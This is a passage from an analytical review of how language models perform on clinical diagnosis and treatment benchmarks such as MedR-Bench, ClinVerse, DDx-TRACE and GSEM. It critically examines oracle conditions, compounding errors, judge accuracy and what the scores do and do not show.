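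The researchers also report that DxDirector-7B outperformed physicians on 344 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, by 38.4% to 32.5%, a difference of about 20 cases. As a comparison of information gathering, this would be fair only if the physicians had also started from the complaint and had to ask for everything else. The journal publishes these cases because they are rare or instructive, so the 32.5% doesn't show how often doctors are right about ordinary patients.

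### The stage at which models fail

A single score for the final diagnosis does not show where in an encounter a model went wrong. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues scored 21 models at each stage of 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each vignette revealed the case in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, management and other clinical reasoning. The models did not have to ask for findings, because the vignettes supplied them.

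The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. In 2023, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* reported the same weakness in ChatGPT, which did best on the final diagnosis, at 76.9%, and worst on the initial differential.

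The 80% failure rate exaggerates the models' weakness, because a differential diagnosis contains several correct answers and a model passed a question only if it included all of them and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 82% of the time. If its errors are unrelated, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time. When Rao and colleagues gave partial credit, the models still scored about 21 points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis, which is a substantial weakness. It may help explain the poor questioning in the conversation tests, since a model is unlikely to ask about a disease it has not included among the possibilities.

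The researchers also combined the five stages into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted a model's accuracy at each stage on a five-pointed radar chart and measured the area inside, as a share of the area for perfect accuracy. If *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the five accuracies in order around the chart,

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5.

A model with the same accuracy *a* at every stage therefore scores *a*². This explains most of the difference between the models' overall accuracy (81% to 90%) and their PrIME-LLM scores (0.64 to 0.78). Squaring lowers the numbers and spreads them out, so reading 0.78 as "78% correct" underestimates the model's accuracy. The two measures still ranked the models almost identically.

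The researchers left optional reasoning modes off and did not let the models search the web, which probably lowered the scores. They also did not give the questions to clinicians, so nobody knows how often a doctor would produce exactly the list in the answer key.

Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicalMC*, followed patients for longer, from admission to discharge. Their 5,804 English cases, taken from published case reports, cover about five phases of illness and treatment on average, and the model has to reassess the patient in each. The researchers scored the answers by how closely they matched what was in the report:

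| Task on the English cases | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations recommended at first | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Preliminary diagnosis | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| First treatment plan | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Final diagnosis | 93.1% | 58.5% |

Both models did much better on the final diagnosis than on the preliminary one. But for the final diagnosis, a model has the record of the whole hospital stay, including earlier assessments and treatments, which may nearly identify the disease. The models scored low on examinations because they recommended few of the tests in the report, though some of the tests they left out may have been optional.

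Averaged over all the tasks, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 47.8% and humans scored 87.5%. The gap of almost 40 points is large, but the average combines several kinds of score, some of which measure overlap with a reference answer, so 47.8% is not the percentage of patients the model would have managed correctly.

### How errors add up over a case

Even a model that is usually right at each step will often make a mistake somewhere in a case. If it gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes a share *pⁿ* of cases without a mistake. Suppose a case has five steps: taking the history, examining the patient, choosing tests, making the diagnosis and choosing a treatment. With 90% accuracy per step, the model completes about 59% of cases without an error (0.9⁵), as with the five-statement questions in the Polish exams. With 95% accuracy per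 step the figure is 77%, and with 99% it is 95%.

The model could get 90% of cases fully right if the errors all fell in the same difficult cases, but it would get only 50% if no case contained more than one error.

Groups of exam questions about the same patient provide a partial check on this arithmetic. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, September 2026) tested four models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam. Each case had two to four multiple-choice questions, for a total of 473. The researchers counted a case as correct only if the model answered all of its questions correctly, and calculated how many cases each model would be expected to get right if its errors were unrelated.

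| Model | Questions correct | Cases fully correct | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The models scored 10 to 18 points lower on complete cases than on individual questions, which Cha and colleagues describe as a substantial decline. Multiplying the question-level accuracies gives expected case scores within about 3 points of the observed ones, so it accounts for the whole decline. The models showed no extra difficulty with cases that have several parts. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than expected, probably because their errors tended to fall in the same cases.

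The researchers asked each question in a separate chat, so the study could not show what happens when one mistake leads to another. In 156 of the 189 cases, a later question depended on an earlier one, such as a treatment question that followed from the diagnosis. A model that chose the wrong diagnosis started afresh on the treatment question, but in a continuous encounter it would probably have treated the wrong disease. Such cases already contained a mistake, so the number of error-free cases would not fall, but the failures would be more serious.

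Counting only perfect cases can also be too harsh. A doctor who orders an unnecessary blood test but gives the right treatment has made an error that may not harm anyone, and follow-up gives doctors a chance to correct more serious errors. In the example, 59% of cases have no errors, but the other 41% of patients would not necessarily be harmed.

### How much of the loss comes from the simulation

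Models may do badly on the interactive tests because the patients are artificial and the records are incomplete. In Hx2Dx, a model that requests a sensible test the original doctors never ordered is told the result is unavailable, whereas a real hospital could run the test. The simulated patient in MedRoundsQA answers "no" when asked about a symptom the record does not mention, although the real patient may have had it. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that their patient agent was sometimes unreliable on questions that went beyond the vignette, and that this may have made the models look less accurate than they are.

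Incomplete records cannot be the whole explanation. In the paired tests, the complete and interactive versions of a case draw on the same record, so if a model diagnoses the complete version correctly, the record must contain enough information for that model to find the answer. Gaps in the record may still make the search harder, because the model may reasonably ask for information that the original doctors never collected.

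The simulated patients seem to have followed their instructions well. When the vignette covered a question, the patient agent in CRAFT-MD almost never gave a false answer, and about 94% of its replies were both relevant and complete. Mohamed and colleagues tried three language models as the patient on 100 cases, with GPT-4o as the doctor, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points. A test this small could have missed a somewhat larger effect, but the choice of patient model is unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points.

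The way the patient communicates matters more. Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same but varied the patient's level of education, and diagnostic accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels. Ravenda and colleagues told their simulated patient to answer briefly and volunteer nothing. They reasoned that a talkative patient would give away the case in reply to one open question, and the test would then reward models that ask very little. This is a sensible way to test questioning, but many real patients volunteer information. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how forthcoming the designers make the patient.

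A simulation can also make the task too easy. A simulated patient working from a script does not forget when the pain began or hide an embarrassing detail, and medical tests return results immediately and at no cost. Real encounters could be easier or harder for a model than these simulations, so the measured drops of roughly 11 to 39 points do not reliably predict what would happen in a clinic.

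The largest gap in the evidence is that no doctors took the interactive tests. Hager and colleagues gave their doctors all the findings, and the dermatologists in CRAFT-MD read complete vignettes. Doctors would probably also do worse if they had to start from a single sentence and extract each fact from a terse simulated patient. The paired tests are good evidence that a model's score on complete cases overstates how well it diagnoses when it has to gather the information, but they do not show how much better a doctor would be at gathering it.

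## Oracle diagnosis: naming the disease when every finding is supplied

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that always answers a certain kind of question correctly. Medical AI researchers use the word for a test condition in which they give a model correct information that it would otherwise have to find or infer. By that definition, the tests with complete vignettes in CRAFT-MD and complete records in MedRoundsQA were oracle conditions.

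Some oracle settings do more of the doctor's work than others. Suppose a patient arrives with a cough and turns out to have tuberculosis. Researchers could give the model any of the following, in increasing order of help:

- every finding, including the chest X-ray itself, so that the model need not decide what to ask or which tests to order
- a radiologist's written description of the X-ray, so that it need not spot the cavity in the lung
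- a short list of diseases that includes tuberculosis, so that it only has to choose
- the diagnosis, so that it only has to plan the treatment.

Like a typical multiple-choice exam question, oracle diagnosis in MedR-Bench supplies the findings and written descriptions of any scans, but it doesn't include the diagnosis or a list of answers to choose from.

Researchers use oracle diagnosis tests to find which step fails. If a model's score jumps when it receives all the findings, its main difficulty was probably gathering them. If the score barely moves, the model may lack medical knowledge or reason badly, or the cases may be impossible to solve from the record.

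### How MedR-Bench turns case reports into tests

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built MedR-Bench from case reports, articles in which doctors describe a single patient, often because the illness was rare or instructive. They collected 3,817 open-access reports, choosing only those published after July 2024 to keep the cases out of the models' training data. This should have worked for OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose training data end in October 2023 and June 2024. The developers of the other three models have not disclosed an end date, so the researchers could not rule out that those models had seen the cases in training.

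GPT-4o discarded the reports that were not about diagnosis or treatment and rewrote the rest in a standard format. This produced 957 diagnosis cases, 491 of them involving rare diseases, and 496 treatment cases. Only the treatment cases supply the diagnosis.

One diagnosis case describes a three-week-old girl who is vomiting and lethargic. Her skin has darkened since birth and she is not gaining weight. Her genitals look normal and the doctor can feel no lumps in her abdomen. The record then lists five tests:

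- blood tests, with low sugar, low sodium and high potassium
- an ultrasound, with enlarged adrenal glands
- a brain MRI, with signs of damage from low blood sugar
- hormone tests, with too little cortisol and aldosterone
- a genetic test, with a mutation in both copies of a gene called StAR.

The answer is congenital lipoid adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder in which the adrenal glands cannot make enough steroid hormones.

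Each model attempted the cases under three conditions. In the one-turn condition, it received the history and physical examination, requested tests once, and gave a diagnosis after receiving the results. In the free-turn condition, it could request tests for up to five turns. In the oracle condition, it received the history, the examination and every recorded test result at the start. GPT-4o supplied the results in the first two conditions, and replied that no information was available if the report did not mention a requested test.

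The models received no answer options and no diagnosis in any of the three conditions. The oracle prompt contained only the case summary and a request to reason step by step and name the disease. GPT-4o judged the answers, accepting synonyms and correct diagnoses that came with additional complications. When the researchers checked its verdicts on 100 cases, 96 were right.

GPT-4o wrote each summary from the full report, which included the diagnosis, and its instructions were to summarise the "key information of the patient for diagnosis". It may therefore have left out findings that suggested other diseases. The instructions for treatment cases included a warning not to reveal how the treatment turned out, but those for diagnosis cases had no similar warning about revealing the disease. The summary of the infant's case does not name her disease, although it includes a genetic result that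 comes close to identifying it. GPT-4o also had to ignore images and tables, which may have made some cases harder because results that appeared only there were left out.

### What the five models scored

These are the results in the March 2025 version of the paper:

| Model | Recorded tests requested, one turn | Recorded tests requested, free turns | Correct diagnosis, one turn | Correct diagnosis, free turns | Correct diagnosis, oracle |
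|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.61% | 40.67% | 71.79% | 76.18% | 89.76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.12% | 39.88% | 68.55% | 68.76% | 86.83% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 39.90% | 40.83% | 63.74% | 74.71% | 85.06% |
| Baichuan-M1 (medical model) | 37.88% | 36.99% | 66.77% | 61.23% | 84.43% |
| o3-mini | 38.47% | 38.22% | 64.99% | 67.19% | 83.91% |

Every model did far better with all the results. DeepSeek-R1 got 28.2% of cases wrong after one round of requests and 10.2% in the oracle condition, so complete results removed nearly two-thirds of its errors. The five models gained about 19 points on average. The judge's error rate is too low to explain that gain, but it makes the order of the models less certain. DeepSeek-R1 led Gemini by only 3 points in the oracle condition, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Qiu and colleagues describe the oracle results as over 85% accuracy,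 though two of the five models fell just short of that.

The models requested fewer than half of the tests in the case reports, partly because the prompt told them that too many requests would be inappropriate. Many of their requests also matched nothing in the report. In the one-turn condition, only 31.5% of DeepSeek-R1's requests and 22.8% of Gemini's matched a recorded test. Some of the unmatched requests may have been for sensible tests that the original doctors did not order or did not mention.

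DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 72% of the cases after requesting only 44% of the tests. In some cases the history and examination may have been enough. MedR-Bench has no condition that gives a model only those two, so nobody knows how many cases DeepSeek-R1 could have solved without any tests.

Another reason is that the 44% figure weights every test equally. The infant had five recorded tests. A model that requested only the genetic test would have scored 20% and had almost all the information it needed, while one that requested the other four would have scored 80% and still had to work out which adrenal disorder she had.

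The simulation may also have made the diagnosis easier. The request from o3-mini mentioned a different gene, CYP21A2, but the researchers report that both models whose answers they printed used the StAR result to reach the diagnosis. A real laboratory might have tested only the gene on the request form.

Extra turns did not help the models find more tests, and they often asked again for results they already had or that GPT-4o had said were unavailable. But QwQ's accuracy rose by 11 points, which halved its gap to the oracle condition. Qiu and colleagues think that it and other models benefited from reconsidering the evidence. If so, about half of the gap between QwQ's one-turn and oracle scores came from too little reasoning about the results it had, and missing results explain at most the other half. QwQ may also have requested different tests, which the average number of tests would not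 show. Baichuan-M1 became less accurate with more turns, possibly because the longer conversations strained its limited memory for text.

In the oracle condition, all five models scored slightly higher on rare diseases than on the full set. For Baichuan-M1, the figures imply about 88% on rare diseases and 80% on the rest. The researchers take this as a sign of robust medical knowledge. Another possible explanation is that reports of rare diseases more often include a genetic test or biopsy that nearly reveals the diagnosis. The one-turn scores fit that explanation, because the models had no clear advantage on rare diseases when they had to request the tests themselves.

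The models scored lower on completeness of reasoning than on diagnostic accuracy. In the oracle condition, GPT-4o judged that their explanations contained 75% to 83% of the reasoning steps in the case reports. A doctor can reach the right diagnosis through different reasoning, so a missing step is not necessarily a mistake. However, a model that names the disease from one decisive result shows less about its reasoning than one that also rules out the alternatives.

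All five models date from November 2024 to January 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 would do. The newer models that Rao and colleagues tested also did best on the final diagnosis, but on different cases, so their results cannot be used to update the 89.76% figure. Other tests with oracle conditions have included newer models, and in some of those tests complete information helped much less.

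### Complete cases from five sources

Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, collected 4,421 diagnostic cases from five public sources, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and removed any mention of the diagnosis from the case descriptions. A simulated patient answered questions using only the case description. After each answer, the tested system listed three possible diagnoses, with no answer options to choose from, and gave its confidence in each. The conversation ended when the system's confidence in one diagnosis reached 95%, or after 20 turns.

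The researchers compared a basic GPT-4o agent with their own system, MeDxAgent, which runs on the same model. MeDxAgent adds a summary of the conversation, opinions from ten simulated physicians, a database linking symptoms to diseases, and a component that looks for missing evidence. In the oracle condition, GPT-4o received the complete case at the start.

| Source of cases | Number of cases | Basic agent | MeDxAgent | Complete case |
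|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 200 | 52.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| DiagnosisArena | 897 | 18.8% | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| MedMCQA | 847 | 57.3% | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| MedQA | 1,489 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 68.6% |
| PubMed case reports | 988 | 60.9% | 66.6% | 92.0% |
| Mean of the five | 4,421 | 47.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

Even with complete information, GPT-4o got a third of the diagnoses wrong on average. Its scores ranged from 31.7% on DiagnosisArena to 92.0% on the PubMed cases, although both contain published case reports. An oracle score therefore depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose, and the 89.76% in MedR-Bench does not mean models can diagnose nine in ten patients once their test results are available.

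Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been trained on the PubMed reports. A model might recognise a report from its full text but not from a conversation in plain language. The oracle score would then partly reflect memorisation, and the gap would overstate how much accuracy falls when the model has to ask questions. Without the PubMed cases, MeDxAgent would trail the oracle condition by about 5 points on average instead of 9. But the MedR-Bench models scored nearly as high on more recent reports, which they are less likely to have memorised. Published reports may instead be easy to solve when they include the test that settled the diagnosis.

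On the CRAFT-MD cases, MeDxAgent scored slightly higher than GPT-4o did with the complete case. The difference is two patients, so it could be chance, but the same thing happened with xAI's Grok 4.1. MeDxAgent can score higher because it also reasons differently. It consults several simulated physicians before it answers, which may make up for the facts it fails to collect.

The form of the information also matters. Adding only the summary raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.9% without giving the model any new facts. Johri and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit when they condensed GPT-4's conversations into a paragraph. A complete case is already a tidy written description, so part of its advantage over a conversation may come from how it is written.

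The timing of questions had a much larger effect. When the agent began asking questions to separate its leading diagnoses at turn 10, it scored 52.8%. When it began at turn 2, it scored 34.7%, well below the basic agent. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick with an early guess and look only for evidence about it. A model in the oracle condition asks no questions, so anchoring cannot affect its questioning.

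MeDxAgent's 10-point improvement over the basic agent probably overstates what the design would add elsewhere. At each stage, the researchers used GPT-4o and kept the version that scored best on the same cases. The finished system improved Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 2 to 3 points on average, and both models scored lower with it than with the basic agent on the PubMed cases. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o having more room to improve.

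### Hospital records with a diagnosis code as the key

Published reports describe patients whom someone thought worth writing about, whereas *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records from Boston and an intensive-care database from Salzburg. It turns these into 150,000 cases and tests models on random samples of 100. The model starts from the patient's complaint, questions a simulated patient and orders tests. If the record lacks a test, a trained predictor supplies a plausible result, so the model can't take "not available" as a hint that the real doctors did not suspect a disease. MedR-Bench does give that hint.

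ClinVerse also uses no model judge. The tested model must answer with a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and a program compares it with the patient's main diagnosis. There are two scores, a broader one that requires only the right group of related diseases and a narrower one that requires the right three-character code. For example, if the patient has bacterial pneumonia (J15), an answer of unspecified pneumonia (J18) is correct on the broader score but wrong on the narrower one.

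Given all the information, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.6% on the broader measure and 45.8% on the narrower one. The best model that had to gather the information itself, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 40.4% and 32.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude from the gap that gathering evidence is a major bottleneck. But Sol and Luna are different models, so some of the 14-point gap on the broader measure may reflect a difference in medical ability.

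A comparison within one small model, Qwen3-8B, gives cleaner evidence:

| Qwen3-8B | Patient information collected | Correct disease group | Correct three-character code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering its own information | 14.3% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| The same, after training in ClinVerse | 6.7% | 28.6% | 16.6% |
| All information supplied, no training | – | 32.6% | 17.5% |

Complete information raised both diagnostic scores by nearly 10 points. Training raised the narrower score almost as much, even though the trained model got less information from the patient. The trained model ordered slightly more of the useful tests, and it may also have learned which codes are common in these records or how to choose a code. Better use of limited information closed most of the gap between the first and last rows on the narrower score, so the gap was not a fixed effect of missing information.

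Sol's 54.6% is far below DeepSeek-R1's 89.76% in MedR-Bench, although Sol is more than a year newer. Sol is still unlikely to be the worse diagnostician. A hospital patient may have heart failure, pneumonia and kidney disease at once, and the answer key accepts only the recorded main diagnosis. The researchers also removed text that revealed the diagnosis and kept only the findings section of each radiology report, which leaves out the radiologist's conclusion. Real records may also be harder to interpret, but the study does not show how much each of these differences matters.

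ClinVerse also tested how often simulated patients could be made to reveal facts they should withhold. A single simulator with access to the whole record disclosed information about test results in 87.0% of attempts. Restricting its access and making it check its own replies reduced this to 13.5%. When a simulator leaks information, models can obtain results they never properly requested, which raises their scores and makes the gap to the oracle condition look too small.

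### Seeing the scan compared with reading the report

A model can order a scan that contains the decisive finding and still fail to notice it. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) separates ordering a scan from interpreting it. The study tested 13 models that can process images, using 191 cases from neuroradiology, the branch of radiology that deals with the brain and spine. Each model started with a short patient history and requested up to six imaging studies, one at a time. After each request, it updated a list of four possible diagnoses and their probabilities.

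The researchers then changed what some of the models received. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the top diagnosis matched a marking scheme for the case:

| What the models received | Mean diagnosis score |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.26 |
| Images they requested | 0.39 |
| All images at once | 0.42 |
| All images, in the order doctors preferred | 0.44 |
| Images they requested, with experts' written findings | 0.58 |

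Supplying all the images upfront raised the models' score by only 0.03. Written findings raised it by 0.19, even though the models still had to request each study. The main obstacle in these cases was seeing what was in the images. The written findings also helped the models plan which studies to request next. They requested 73% of the studies that doctors considered essential, up from 64%.

MedR-Bench could not have detected this weakness because it describes every scan in words in its oracle, one-turn and free-turn conditions. Its oracle scores indicate how well a model can diagnose from a radiologist's reading, and they may greatly overstate how well the same model would diagnose from the scan itself.

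Even when given experts' findings, the models averaged 0.58. Most of the remaining shortfall presumably comes from weak medical reasoning or stopping too early, although the grading may contribute. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. It came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the diagnosis score.

Another measure was how often a model reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis after obtaining all the imaging that doctors had labelled essential. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so in 30.9% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 15.8%. In one case GPT-5.4 Mini earned full marks for diagnosing caudal regression syndrome, a defect in the development of the lower spine, without requesting the relevant MRI scans. Such a guess might be wrong for the next patient with a similar history. But "essential" reflects the judgement of the doctors who did the labelling, and another doctor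 might have been confident with less imaging.

### What an oracle score bounds

The gain from an oracle setting can be expressed as a share of the model's errors. If a model scores *u* when it works unaided and *o* in the oracle setting, the oracle removes a share

(*o* − *u*)/(1 − *u*)

of the shortfall. The four tests give very different answers:

| Test and model | What the oracle supplied | Unaided | Oracle | Share of shortfall removed |
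|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 (one turn) | All test results, in words | 71.8% | 89.8% | 64% |
| MeDxAgent, basic GPT-4o agent | The complete case, in words | 47.1% | 66.8% | 37% |
| ClinVerse, untrained Qwen3-8B (disease group) | All patient information and test results | 23.2% | 32.6% | 12% |
| DDx-TRACE, mean of several models | All images | 0.39 | 0.42 | About 5% |
| DDx-TRACE, mean of several models | Experts' findings for requested images | 0.39 | 0.58 | 31% |

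The tests used different models, cases and scoring, so the table cannot rank the causes of error in general. Models were nearly reliable at diagnosis when given published case reports with the scans described in words, but not when given hospital records or raw images. The MedR-Bench results alone therefore don't show that models diagnose reliably whenever they have the information.

An oracle score is a reasonable estimate of how the same model, reasoning in the same way, would do if it asked for everything in the record. It isn't a strict upper limit, because a better method of reasoning can raise both the oracle score and the score the model gets when it has to ask for findings, as MeDxAgent's small lead on the CRAFT-MD cases suggests. More information can also make a model less accurate, as it did for some of the models that Hager and colleagues tested. A doctor can go beyond the record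 by repeating a doubtful test or asking a question that the original team never asked.

Errors in an oracle setting are easier to interpret. If DeepSeek-R1 misses 10% of cases when given every recorded result, better test ordering from the same list could not fix those errors. The model may have reasoned badly, the summary may have left out something important, or the judge may have rejected a correct answer. The judge was correct in 96 of 100 verdicts, so judging errors alone could account for a noticeable part of that 10%.

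An oracle score is much weaker evidence of how well a model would diagnose the patients it would see in practice. Case reports nearly always end with a diagnosis, because doctors seldom publish a case they could not solve. Many patients leave a clinic without one, and sometimes the right answer is that the evidence does not yet support any diagnosis. MedR-Bench gives a model no credit for that answer. Qiu and colleagues also did not give their cases to doctors, so it is unknown whether a specialist would score above or below 89.76% with the same summaries.

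## Choosing treatment when the diagnosis is supplied

An oracle diagnosis case ends once the model has named the disease. A doctor still has to choose a treatment, and two good doctors may choose differently. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a lung, which has a high chance of being cancer. If the patient is unlikely to come back, an immediate biopsy may be best. If the health system can ensure a follow-up appointment, the biopsy can wait until then. A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan first, and one with a limited life expectancy might only need repeat scans.

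Other illnesses and allergies narrow the choice further, and the plan may have to change as the patient responds. Google Research likewise notes that once a diagnosis is established, the best plan often depends on monitoring, the patient's preferences and what the health system can provide.

### The MedR-Bench treatment results

In each of MedR-Bench's 496 treatment cases, the model receives the history, the examination, the recorded test results and the correct diagnosis, and has to select a treatment. Qiu and colleagues gave this test to the same five models that had scored 84% to 90% on oracle diagnosis:

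| Model | All 496 cases | 95% confidence interval | 165 rare-disease cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M1 (medical model) | 30.65% | 26.57–34.72% | 30.30% | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.51% | 26.43–34.58% | 27.27% | −3.24 |
| o3-mini | 27.03% | 23.09–30.97% | 23.17% | −3.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 25.66% | 21.80–29.52% | 23.78% | −1.88 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 20.89% | 17.12–24.66% | 19.61% | −1.28 |

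Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on rare diseases to gaps in the general models' knowledge of treatments, and Baichuan-M1's steadier score to its medical training. The evidence for either conclusion is weak. With only 165 rare-disease cases, each model's score on them has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. Even o3-mini, which had the largest drop, scored only about 6 points lower on rare diseases than on the remaining cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

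The gap between diagnosis and treatment scores is far too large to be chance. But the two tests use different patients and marking rules, so the 59-point difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores doesn't measure how much harder treatment is.

### How a plan is marked

GPT-4o prepared the answer key by condensing the treatment in each case report into a single sentence. It also marked the answers, in these steps:

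1. The tested model reads the case, reasons step by step and states its selected treatment without further explanation.
2. GPT-4o picks out keywords from the patient's case, and a search engine looks them up on the web.
3. GPT-4o compares the model's plan with the plan in the case report. It accepts the model's plan if the two mean the same thing, or if the model's plan contains the recorded one and adds some extra care.
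4. If the plans differ, GPT-4o checks the search results for evidence that the model's plan also suits the disease. If it finds none, it marks the plan wrong.

The web search gives a reasonable alternative some chance of being accepted. However, its keywords come from the patient's case, not the model's proposal, so it may find nothing about the treatment the model chose. A plan that differs from the report is therefore counted as wrong by default. There is also no partial credit, so a plan with the right operation and the wrong drug may score the same as one that gets both wrong.

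One case shows how loosely the judge can apply these rules. A 68-year-old man has a rare form of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder that makes his skin extremely fragile. He also has high blood pressure, which is well controlled by a combination pill containing hydrochlorothiazide. Sulfa drugs once gave him a rash. The recorded plan is to protect his skin, begin gentle physical therapy, monitor his heart and blood vessels, and continue his blood pressure treatment "as prescribed". DeepSeek-R1 replaced the pill with lisinopril because hydrochlorothiazide is chemically related to sulfa drugs. The judge accepted this change, though another doctor might have left him on a pill that he tolerated and that worked.

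*CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also uses doctors' recorded decisions as the answer key. It compares models' prescriptions with the drugs that hospital doctors ordered soon after admission, an average of 18 per patient, and scores the match at four levels, from the part of the body a drug acts on down to its chemical group. A model that picks a drug closely related to the doctor's choice gets credit at the broader levels, but one that picks a sensible drug of a quite different kind may get none.

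### Clinical error or disagreement

When Qiu and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts on 100 treatment cases, 84 were right, compared with 96 for diagnosis. They do not report whether the 16 mistakes were wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. If the same error rate held for the whole set, the best score would rise from about 31% to 47% if all the mistakes were wrong rejections, and fall to about 15% if all were wrong acceptances. The judge's mistakes in applying its rules therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the treatment and diagnosis scores.

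The rules themselves could explain more of it. The check measured how well GPT-4o compared each plan with the reference. A reviewer could agree that a plan didn't match the reference and still be willing to use it to treat the patient.

The models' reasoning gives some support to this possibility. GPT-4o, again using web searches, judged at least 94% of each model's useful reasoning steps on the treatment cases to be factually correct, so false medical statements probably don't explain most of the rejected plans. But a plan can be based on true facts and still be a bad choice, for example if it recommends a standard drug that has already failed in that patient. The models' explanations also left out 22% to 32% of the reasoning steps in the case reports.

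*GSEM* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes two MedR-Bench cases that show both kinds of rejection. In the first, a 50-year-old man has a sarcoma that has spread. He has had surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and his tumours are now shrinking on their own. The recorded plan is to watch him closely and give no further drugs while this continues. An AI system called ReMe recommended starting the cancer drug pazopanib at once. This looks like a clinical error, since the drug would expose him to side effects while his tumours were already shrinking.

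The second patient is a 49-year-old man with severe abdominal injuries and unstable blood pressure. His surgeons removed the damaged head of his pancreas and part of his bowel in the first emergency operation. ReMe proposed first controlling the bleeding and draining the injured area, then reconstructing it 24 to 48 hours later. Han and colleagues count this as wrong too, but operating in stages is a recognised approach for unstable trauma patients. The surgeons, who could see the injuries, may have been right, but a written summary gives much less basis for calling the alternative a mistake.

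Case reports probably make such disagreements more common, because doctors often publish a case when the treatment was unusual. Nobody knows how often they occur, since Qiu and colleagues did not ask doctors to plan treatment for the same patients. A score of 30% would be much less concerning if independent specialists matched the recorded plan only half the time than if they matched it nine times in ten. The low scores probably reflect both poor choices and reasonable alternatives, and the published results do not show how much each contributes.

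### A later score of 94%

Han and colleagues report that their system, GSEM, chose the right treatment in 94.59% of MedR-Bench cases, about three times the best score in the original paper. The task was the same, but the system could use other MedR-Bench cases, and a different model judged the answers.

GSEM gives a language model a memory of past cases without retraining it. The model attempts each practice case five times. GSEM then compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and stores short lessons about what to do or avoid. One lesson covers an ectopic pregnancy in the part of the fallopian tube that passes through the wall of the womb. If methotrexate has failed and the patient is in pain but stable, the lesson is to remove the affected tissue by keyhole surgery. When a new case arrives, the model searches a network of related lessons for those that apply.

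Han and colleagues built the memory from MedR-Bench cases and tested the system on 148 treatment cases that they had held back. They ran it with two underlying models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-35B, and compared it with simpler ways of using stored lessons:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 57.43% | 60.14% |
| Simple lookup of five lessons | 84.46% | 51.35% |
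| A-Mem, another memory system | 92.57% | 65.54% |
| GSEM | 94.59% | 66.89% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.43% on treatment without any memory, nearly twice the older DeepSeek-R1's 30.51%. Its oracle diagnosis score in these tests was 87.87%, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 89.76%. Better medical ability could have nearly doubled the treatment score without improving diagnosis, but that seems unlikely. A change in marking is a more natural explanation, since Han and colleagues used the underlying models as judges in place of GPT-4o and do not report whether they kept the web search. The 148 test cases may also have been easier than the full 496.

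The remaining 37 points, from 57.43% to 94.59%, came from the memory. A generally lenient judge cannot explain that gain, because it would also have raised the score of the model alone. The lessons may have taught DeepSeek-V3.2 some useful medicine, but they may also have taught it what kind of plan the answer key tends to contain and how much detail to give. GSEM raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score only from 74.62% to 74.84% on the MedQA portion of the 2025 collection of hard exam questions that Han and colleagues also used. However, its lessons came from case reports, so they may have had little bearing on exam questions.

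The memory helped Qwen3.5-35B much less, raising its score by under 7 points. When Qwen searched the memory and DeepSeek wrote the answer, the score was 95.95%, compared with 61.49% when the roles were reversed. The 94.59% score therefore depends heavily on which model writes the plan, and perhaps on which model judges it.

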